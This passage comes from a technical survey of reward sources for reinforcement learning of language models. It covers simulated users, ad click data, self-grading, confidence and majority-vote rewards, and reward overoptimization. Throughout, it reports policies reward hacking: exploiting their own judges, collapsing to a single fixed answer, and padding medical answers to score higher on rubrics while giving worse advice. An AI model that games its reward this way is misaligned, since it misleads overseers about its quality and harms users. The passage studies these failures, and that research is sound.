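Training with the plain prompted simulator raised the policy's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people liked the policy no better than the starting model. The policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher with the prompted simulator, even though it had not trained with it, and people preferred it to the starting model. In the human study, 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side.

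The choice of simulator mattered most for tasks without a checker. In creative writing, the policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the benchmark's criteria than the policy trained with the plain prompted simulator. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant.

This result makes scores from the training simulator hard to trust, including RLVER's 79.2. It also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which helped people even though a prompted model played its users. CollabLLM's reward included reference solutions and a penalty for long conversations, and its policy was larger, which could explain the different results.

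Fine-tuning on human messages isn't a general remedy either. UserLM-8B, a simulator that other researchers trained on WildChat, had an index of only 62.0 in the customer-service tests of Zhou and colleagues. It sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as the service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame its limited ability to follow complicated instructions. That ability matters more for simulating a customer with a booking number and a list of conditions than for simulating someone who wants a story.

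### Reward from real clicks

Developers can avoid simulating people if they have a record of what people did. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind this tool on past clicks. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and audience, so any difference in click rate probably came from the text. The researchers paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click rate as better, and trained a reward model on the pairs. That model supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with penalties for long texts and for moving away from the starting model.

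In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States got either the new model or one trained only to imitate good examples. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

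This is stronger evidence of an effect on people than any of the simulations, because the test measured what Facebook users did when they saw the advertisements. It doesn't show that clicks are a better source of reward than a model judge, since no group of advertisers got a policy trained on a judge's scores. A click also doesn't necessarily mean that an advertisement is good. Jiang and colleagues, who are current or former Meta employees, would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal.

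Even here, the reward during training came from a model fitted once to old click data, not from clicks on the policy's own texts. The researchers suggest adding results from those texts in later rounds. The clicks provided information about readers that a language model would otherwise have had to guess. Few other tasks produce such information so quickly or clearly. A reader may take weeks to finish a novel, and a patient's recovery depends on much besides the advice.

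### More conversations with the same simulator

Developers can use more compute on simulation by running more conversations, looking further ahead or using a larger simulator. The compute needed to look ahead grows quickly. Eight candidate answers, each with three continuations of two turns, require 48 simulated user messages and 48 further replies from the policy. Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance the benefit of looking ahead against the compute it requires.

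More conversations make the estimate of an answer's value steadier. Suppose that conversations with real users would give an answer an average reward of V, while the simulator's conversations average V + b. If single conversations vary with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent ones has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A larger n shrinks only the second term. Under GRPO, a bias that is the same for every answer does no harm, but simulators can favour some answers over others. Suppose the simulated teacher reveals her father's birthday in her opening message. Writing a story straight away might then earn 0.85, and asking for the birthday she has already given might earn 0.80. Noise may hide that difference over a handful of conversations, but over thousands the policy reliably learns not to ask, and it will then disappoint a real user who left the birthday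 out.

Suh and colleagues found that whether a larger simulator has less bias depends on how it learned to play a user. With prompted simulators, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer one of 32 billion raised the policy's win rate on real requests from 61.3% to 63.3%, which was within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate was 67.9% at 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

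The extra compute therefore helped when the simulator had human messages to learn from. Those messages are new human data, so the result doesn't support the claim that compute alone is enough. They can also go out of date, because the people in the training data were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and might react differently to a newer assistant. Suh and colleagues checked for this with a second simulator, fine-tuned on conversations from another period with other assistants. The policy trained with the first fine-tuned simulator still scored 82.8 with the second, six points more than any policy trained with a prompted simulator.

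## The model as its own source of reward

The fine-tuned simulators trained better policies because they had learned from people's messages. Developers can instead have the policy supply its own reward, with no second model, labels or clicks. This reward is available for as many rollouts as the hardware can produce.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to train with less human input in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They warn that a score can't replace an expensive label just because it is easier to obtain. It also matters whether the evidence behind the score is independent of the policy. Unit test results and the policy's confidence are both easy to obtain, but the test results don't depend on how confident the policy was, whereas the confidence comes from the same weights that wrote the code. Yang and colleagues argue that rewards with less independent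 evidence are more exposed to exploitation and correlated errors. Using more compute to produce more scores doesn't make that evidence more independent.

A policy's reward can come from its grades of its own answers, from its confidence or consistency, or from how much its reasoning raises the probability it assigns to text written by someone else.

### Grading its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores them itself. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. For example, if the model wrote four stories about a lighthouse and scored them 8, 6, 6 and 3, it would train only on the stories that scored 8 and 3. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch.

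That loop never uses the model's verdicts to train its judging. Meta-Rewarding (2024) added a third role, the "meta-judge", in which the model compares several of its own judgements of the same answer. The model is trained to judge using these comparisons and to write using the scores it gives its answers. This could make the judging more careful, but the meta-judge has the same weights, so a wrong idea of what readers like could persist in all three roles.

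Another method, Self-Taught Evaluators, builds pairs in which one answer is worse by design. The model judges each pair, then trains only on the reasoning that led it to choose the better answer. Building the pairs this way provides a known correct judgment without human labels, but the faults a model produces on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

Yang and colleagues point out that many such systems still start from human-labelled data or use prompts and judging formats that people wrote. The 2025 report on Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also describes a self-critique reward. According to Yang and colleagues, K2's training used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation, so the model didn't have to derive its own standard for a good answer.

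When a task has a checker, researchers can measure how accurate a model's self-grading stays during training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The model marked its own expressions as correct or incorrect, and these marks set the reward. A program separately recorded how often the marks were right. Their accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles solved correctly kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just over 60% to over 80%, while the base model of the same size learned with only one of the two judging prompts.

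He and colleagues count self-grading as an external reward because checking the sum is much easier than finding it. Calling it external seems generous, since the model was still the judge, but a model that can do the arithmetic will usually grade its own answer correctly by calculating whether the expression reaches the target, which it can't do for a story.

### Confidence as a reward

Other methods do without a verdict and reward the policy for being sure of itself. Let p_t be the probability that the model gave to token t of an answer with T tokens, π_t its whole distribution over possible next tokens at that point, H_t the entropy of that distribution (how spread out it is), and U a uniform distribution. He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards and a majority vote on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter base model:

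| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | Text became repetitive |
| Low entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | Text became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Accuracy declined slowly |

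The first two failures follow from the formulas. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a product of about 0.11, while a 100-token answer with 0.9 per token has a product of about 0.00003. The short answer scores higher, although the model gave every token in the long one a higher probability. Averaging removes the advantage of short answers, but a phrase the model has repeated many times may have a probability of 0.99 per token, so repeating it again raises the average.

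Accuracy rose at first and then fell with all five rewards. He and colleagues tried different temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of rollouts, and results eventually got worse with nearly every setting. The most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

How soon collapse occurred depended heavily on the starting model. With the majority vote as the reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model by step 200, so the larger model wasn't more stable here. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning didn't collapse during the run.

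### When the popular answer is wrong

Majority voting replaces a missing answer key with the most common answer among the policy's own samples. This works when the most common answer is correct. If the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the policy answers 18 in 45% of its samples, 12 in 35% and other numbers in the remaining 20%, the vote selects 18.

A group of eight rollouts might contain four answers of 18, three of 12 and one of 7, where 12 is correct. The most common answer is 18, so those four rollouts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the 18s get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update therefore makes the three correct rollouts less likely, whereas with rewards from a checker they would have had an advantage of +1.29.

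He and colleagues derive what happens when training maximizes this reward with a KL penalty of weight β. If p is the majority answer's current share, its share at the optimum is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

and the other answers shrink in proportion. With β = 1, repeating this five times, each time starting from the last result, gives:

| Rounds | 18 (wrong) | 12 (correct) | Other answers |
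|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A real update goes only part of the way to the optimum, so this would take many more steps in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on its initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes and its share keeps growing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

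Drawing more samples makes this worse. With eight samples, the correct answer, 12, gets more votes than 18 about 30% of the time, and the policy then trains on it by luck. With 64 samples, this falls to about 17%, because a larger vote is a better estimate of the policy's most likely answer, which in this case is wrong.

One possible remedy is to give the policy a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order in a simplified model of training on one problem. It can stop 12 from disappearing but can't move it ahead of 18. In the paper's test on 500 mathematics problems, a bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but a single sample was correct less often than without the bonus. The surviving correct answers help only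 if something other than the vote can identify them.

He and colleagues also trained a model on single problems, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

Essays and stories have no final answer to count, so EMPO, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, groups samples that mean similar things and rewards each one in proportion to the size of its group. If five of eight lighthouse stories were about a letter from a drowned lover, each of the five would earn 5/8, and a story with a plot of its own would earn 1/8. Most readers would want the story with its own plot to earn more.

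### Gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how much a mathematics model can improve using the majority vote. At each training step, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. They measured its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With each of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its starting accuracy. With two of them, the peak roughly matched that of a model trained with the answer key.

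The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with the key, and then fell sharply. The training reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same time. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training for more than two epochs (passes through the data) on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

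Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other. A policy that answers "1" to every problem therefore gets the maximum reward without doing any mathematics.

A model whose performance in mathematics collapses may not get worse at everything. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on coding and general knowledge before and after such a collapse. Models trained on a majority vote did about as well after the collapse as before, probably because they had mainly learned to insert a fixed answer at the end of otherwise orderly reasoning. Confidence and entropy rewards concentrated probability on a small set of tokens and affected other tasks differently.

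Small training sets avoided the problem. In He and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did not. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems soon agrees with itself on them, after which all its rollouts get the same reward and learning stops. A steady supply of new problems keeps rewarding the policy for agreement, which it can easily reach by always giving the same answer.

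He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on two other sets of competition problems. The gain can't have come from learning the right answers to those 32. Part of it may have come from learning the expected format, which explained early gains from confidence rewards in earlier research that they cite. Early improvement under such a reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward is higher for better answers.

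Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the collapse by stopping training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. For stories, a developer would need readers or a reference judge to know when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented reward hacking for three epochs, even when they chose those problems without labels, by how often the majority answer came up. But those are the problems on which the majority answer is most likely to be right already.

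### Why a frozen copy behaves differently

In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained the policy on these fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with labels from the changing policy, and accuracy was about as high. Both sets of labels came from the same model and needed no answer key.

The two rewards for an answer y to problem x are

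$$r_{live} = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) = m_\theta(x)] \qquad r_{frozen} = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) = m_0(x)]$$

where m_θ(x) is the current policy's majority answer and m_0(x) is the starting model's. With the live reward, the policy can change its answers to match the labels, or it can change the labels. If it says "1" to everything, every label becomes 1. With the frozen reward, the same trick pays only on problems whose stored label happens to be 1.

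Something similar can happen when a model that judges stories shares the policy's weights. An update that makes the model write more ornate prose may also make it rate ornate prose more highly, so the score could rise even if the stories got no better. A frozen copy prevents this because its score for any given story stays the same, which makes scores comparable across training. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy to judge fiction, with criteria that changed as training went on.

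But a frozen judge isn't independent of the starting model. It keeps all that model's mistakes, so a wrong vote for 18 stays wrong for the whole run. A frozen judge that reads text is also a fixed target, so the policy can search for its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues note that fixed feedback may cover the policy's answers poorly once the policy has changed. A judge that keeps learning could in principle adapt, which was the aim of Meta-Rewarding. *Co-rewarding* uses a teacher that changes more slowly than the policy.

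### The probability of a reference text

The model's probabilities are better evidence when they concern a text that the model didn't write. In this method, the policy reads a prompt x and writes some reasoning z. A program then attaches a reference text a*, such as a published proof, and the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives to it:

$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Reasoning that makes the proof more predictable gets a higher reward. Training doesn't require the policy to write its own proof or a judge to read one.

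Yang and colleagues describe a version for fiction, VR-CLI, in which the policy plans the next chapter of a book. A frozen model computes the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. Perplexity is lower when the text is easier to predict. The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity, so a plan that lowers it from 12 to 9 receives a reward of 25.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed a method called JEPO for reference texts that are too long to match word for word. Ideally, training would maximize the log of the reference's average probability over all possible reasoning, but this is intractable. They maximize a quantity that can't exceed it:

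$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

Suppose that one line of reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1. The log of their average is −1.39, while the average of their logs is −1.61. JEPO narrows this gap by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the log. The update for a single sample has two parts:

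$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)$$

The first part makes useful reasoning more likely. The second trains the model to reproduce the reference, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the reasoning comes before the reference.

On mathematics test problems with short answers, JEPO with four samples did about as well as reinforcement learning with a checker. For long proofs, Tang and colleagues report that training with JEPO made a model better at predicting unseen reference proofs than supervised fine-tuning did. This comparison doesn't measure whether the model's own proofs were correct.

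Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several rewards of this type on two 3-billion-parameter models. In mathematics, the reasoning clearly helped. The Llama model solved 43.3% of one test set after training on log-probability and 42.7% after training with a checker, compared with 14.4% after supervised fine-tuning without reasoning. On long proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, they measured perplexity on held-out reference answers:

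| Model and data | Starting model | Log-probability reward | JEPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning length, before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 tokens |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 tokens |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 tokens |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 tokens |

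The log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning on these tasks, apparently because the policy almost stopped reasoning (last column), which left essentially supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the starting models, shorter reasoning went with a higher probability for the reference answer, which would have pushed the policy towards shorter reasoning from the beginning. Penalties for short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse.

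Using the plain probability instead of its logarithm failed because the reward is practically zero whatever the policy writes, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 300-token proof has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Longer training may therefore be what makes the reasoning useful on proofs, but nobody has shown this by extending the 2026 runs.

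Even if it does, more compute would not be enough by itself, because every prompt also needs a reference text. Many existing human-written texts could serve as references, and He and colleagues expect rewards based on them to scale better than rewards based on the model's confidence. For open-ended writing, though, a single reference is nearly as narrow as an answer key containing one story, so the policy could learn to avoid reasoning that leads to a better ending than the reference's.

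## Training longer against a fixed reward

Many of the self-rewarded mathematics models improved for a few hundred steps and then got worse. In experiments with a checker, a well-built run can keep improving for thousands of steps, though more and more slowly, which suggests that long reinforcement learning doesn't make language models worse under every kind of reward.

### The curve with a checker

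Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to measure how performance grows with compute. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that the model never trained on. The pass rate R after an amount of compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

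$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the pass rate before training, and A is a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of the gain from R_0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In an invented example, R_0 is 0.30, A is 0.60, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The first 5,000 GPU-hours raise the pass rate by 15 points, to 0.45. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raises it by only 1.3 points, from 0.573 to 0.586.

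The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. The curve flattened but did not fall. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) made similarly good predictions for game-playing agents, though it argues that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

Even with a checker, more compute alone was not enough, because the ceiling on performance depended on how Khatri and colleagues set up the training. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, when repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's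 training compute. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Training a weaker setup for longer would only have brought it closer to its lower ceiling.

The ceiling also applies only to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other mathematics tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

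### Gao's law for a learned reward

The classic measurements for a learned reward come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Comparing the training reward with human preferences throughout training would have required too many human labels, so the paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The smaller models then supplied the training reward for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

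The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the training reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a describes the early gain and b how quickly the judge's errors use it up. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and natural logarithms, the formula gives:

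| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.01 |

The peak lies where the slope, a − b − b log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 10.3. The reward there is b times d, or about 3.1. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. If the policy in the example peaked at step 500, then by about step 1,360 it would be no better than the starting model. The training reward would still be rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

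Random errors by the judge don't explain the fall if they are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, as in the earlier example of picking the best of several stories. Gao and colleagues prove that under such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than the score suggests. They conclude that either the noise must have a different distribution or something else causes the fall. Presumably the policy moves towards kinds of text on which the judge is systematically wrong.

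A KL penalty didn't solve the problem. It worked like stopping early, because policies trained with it had the same true reward at a given distance from the starting model as policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

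Drawing more samples and keeping the best follows a related law, d(a − bd). d grows very slowly, from about 2.4 with 1,000 samples to 3.2 with 60,000, so moving far from the starting model takes an enormous number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it at 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond a fit to existing results.

The law for reinforcement learning is an empirical fit with no derivation, and it can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. It also comes from reward models of the GPT-3 generation that wrote no reasoning. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preference labels, with quality judged by GPT-4.

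### How far a set of labels can carry a policy

In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues found that using more compute to train a reward model four times over on the same comparisons did not change the true reward that the policy reached, while training the model once on four times as many comparisons raised that reward substantially. They didn't find a clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons.

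Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

In a simple model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent normal draw. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give the judge no information about the rest, so picking one of the rest gives only average quality on expectation. At best, the policy finds the highest-quality answer among the 2M, whose expected quality grows with the square root of log M. Once K, the policy's distance from the starting model, exceeds about log M, moving further away can't improve quality any more, and the policy risks exploiting the judge's errors.

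Labels have steeply diminishing returns under this law. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter judge labelled up to 300,000 pairs for judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounted for 97–99% of the variation.

The proof assumes that the judge learns nothing from the comparisons about answers outside them. Real judges generalize, and they start with a lot of knowledge from pre-training. A judge that works from a prompt alone has M = 0, so the model would predict no gain. Yet such judges have improved policies in several of the experiments above. The bound is better read as a limit on what a set of labels can add than on RLAIF in general.

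### Errors among the best answers

A judge's average accuracy poorly predicts how soon longer training will go wrong, because training concentrates on the answers the judge scores highest. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate this concentration for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β. If the judge ranks the starting model's answers from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best), the trained policy chooses answers of rank u with probability proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, about 63% of its answers come from the judge's top tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half.

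With a perfect judge, this policy would beat a random answer from the starting model 90.0% of the time. That figure would be 89.8% if the judge ranked the worse half of the answers in exactly reverse order, and 59.5% if it reversed the better half instead. The KL divergence is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell which kind of judge trained the policy by measuring how far it has moved.

Training longer has roughly the same effect as lowering β, because the policy concentrates on an ever smaller group of top-scoring answers. Suppose the judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it reverses the order of the best tenth. The policy's win rate is 89.0% at β = 0.1, 92.3% at β = 0.05 and 91.0% at β = 0.01, and it approaches 90% as β goes to zero. The win rate rises and then falls, as in Gao's law, but it falls less than in the experiments. A real judge can do worse, since it may give top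 marks to bad answers.

A rubric that separates good answers from poor ones can still be a bad reward if it gives all the best answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by having GPT-4.1 compare two high-scoring answers from other models and add criteria that distinguished them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base using rubrics as the reward and compared it with Qwen3-8B, the finished model built on the same base. On medical questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons when the rubric was written from the prompt alone, and 22.4% when the rubric was refined using a pair of answers from a weaker model. The win rate was 26.5% with a pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34.4% with four pairs from a varied group of strong models.

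Reinforcement learning on the plain rubric did worse than imitating Gemini's answers, which gave 25.8%. The improvement came from better examples at the top of the quality range, which the policy's own samples rarely contain. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the rise on HealthBench from 0.300 to 0.351 is somewhat more independent evidence that the better rubrics helped.

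### Winning on the rubric, losing on overall quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers that score higher on a rubric are better. Their Scale AI team includes Gunjal, whose earlier experiments found large benefits from rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions for five passes through the data, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

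At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains were the judge's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit for satisfying part of a criterion, for points the answer only implied, or for being on the right topic.

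The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward was still going up. The policy trained with the better judge improved until the end of training.

The case for training longer with an accurate judge is weaker when the reference judges compare answers without a rubric. The three judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality score fell by 1.02.

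This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's criteria have a similar imbalance, with about three quarters of the weight on content that should be present, so the rising HealthBench score is weak evidence that the judges who disliked the answers were wrong.

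This evidence is also limited because the judges without a rubric are still models, no doctor assessed which of the two policies gave better advice, and each setting had only one training run.

The researchers offer a way to tell when to stop training without a panel of strong judges. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned to follow the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' rubric scores peaked. This method can't detect the second problem, though, because it measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric.

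### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces such losses in medicine to the way a program adds up the criteria, not to the criteria themselves. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts with the usual weighted sum and scored its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were never used in training. These test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

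In a retrained set of models, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so stopping early would have helped little. Early stopping would have helped more in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, where the policy trained against the weak judge improved for 200 steps.

The researchers traced the incentive to the reward itself by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Mentioning one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. This reward has the same weakness as the warfarin rubric, in which enough small merits could outweigh a serious fault. Developers could run a similar test before paying for any training.

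The proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all its points. The other rows of the table show what happened when the researchers changed only one thing about the training:

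| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered about 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also got better results with a single overall score. But every trained policy in the table still did worse on appropriateness than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds points across its groups, so the policy could gain by writing more, and its answers grew to about three times the length of the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave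 out important faults, may account for some of the remaining loss.

Length is harder to dismiss than the table suggests. The lower limit shortened the answers by 42%, but they had been four times as long as the untrained model's, so they were probably still more than twice as long. A KL penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also kept coverage near its starting level, which again resembles stopping training early.

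In this comparison, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two reference judges given no rubric both preferred the trained policy in nearly every writing pair. They disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so a study using only one of them would have reported either a clear success or a clear failure in that field. The paper does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that a policy may work new material into a story where it would only append it to medical advice.

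### How long a flaw can stay hidden

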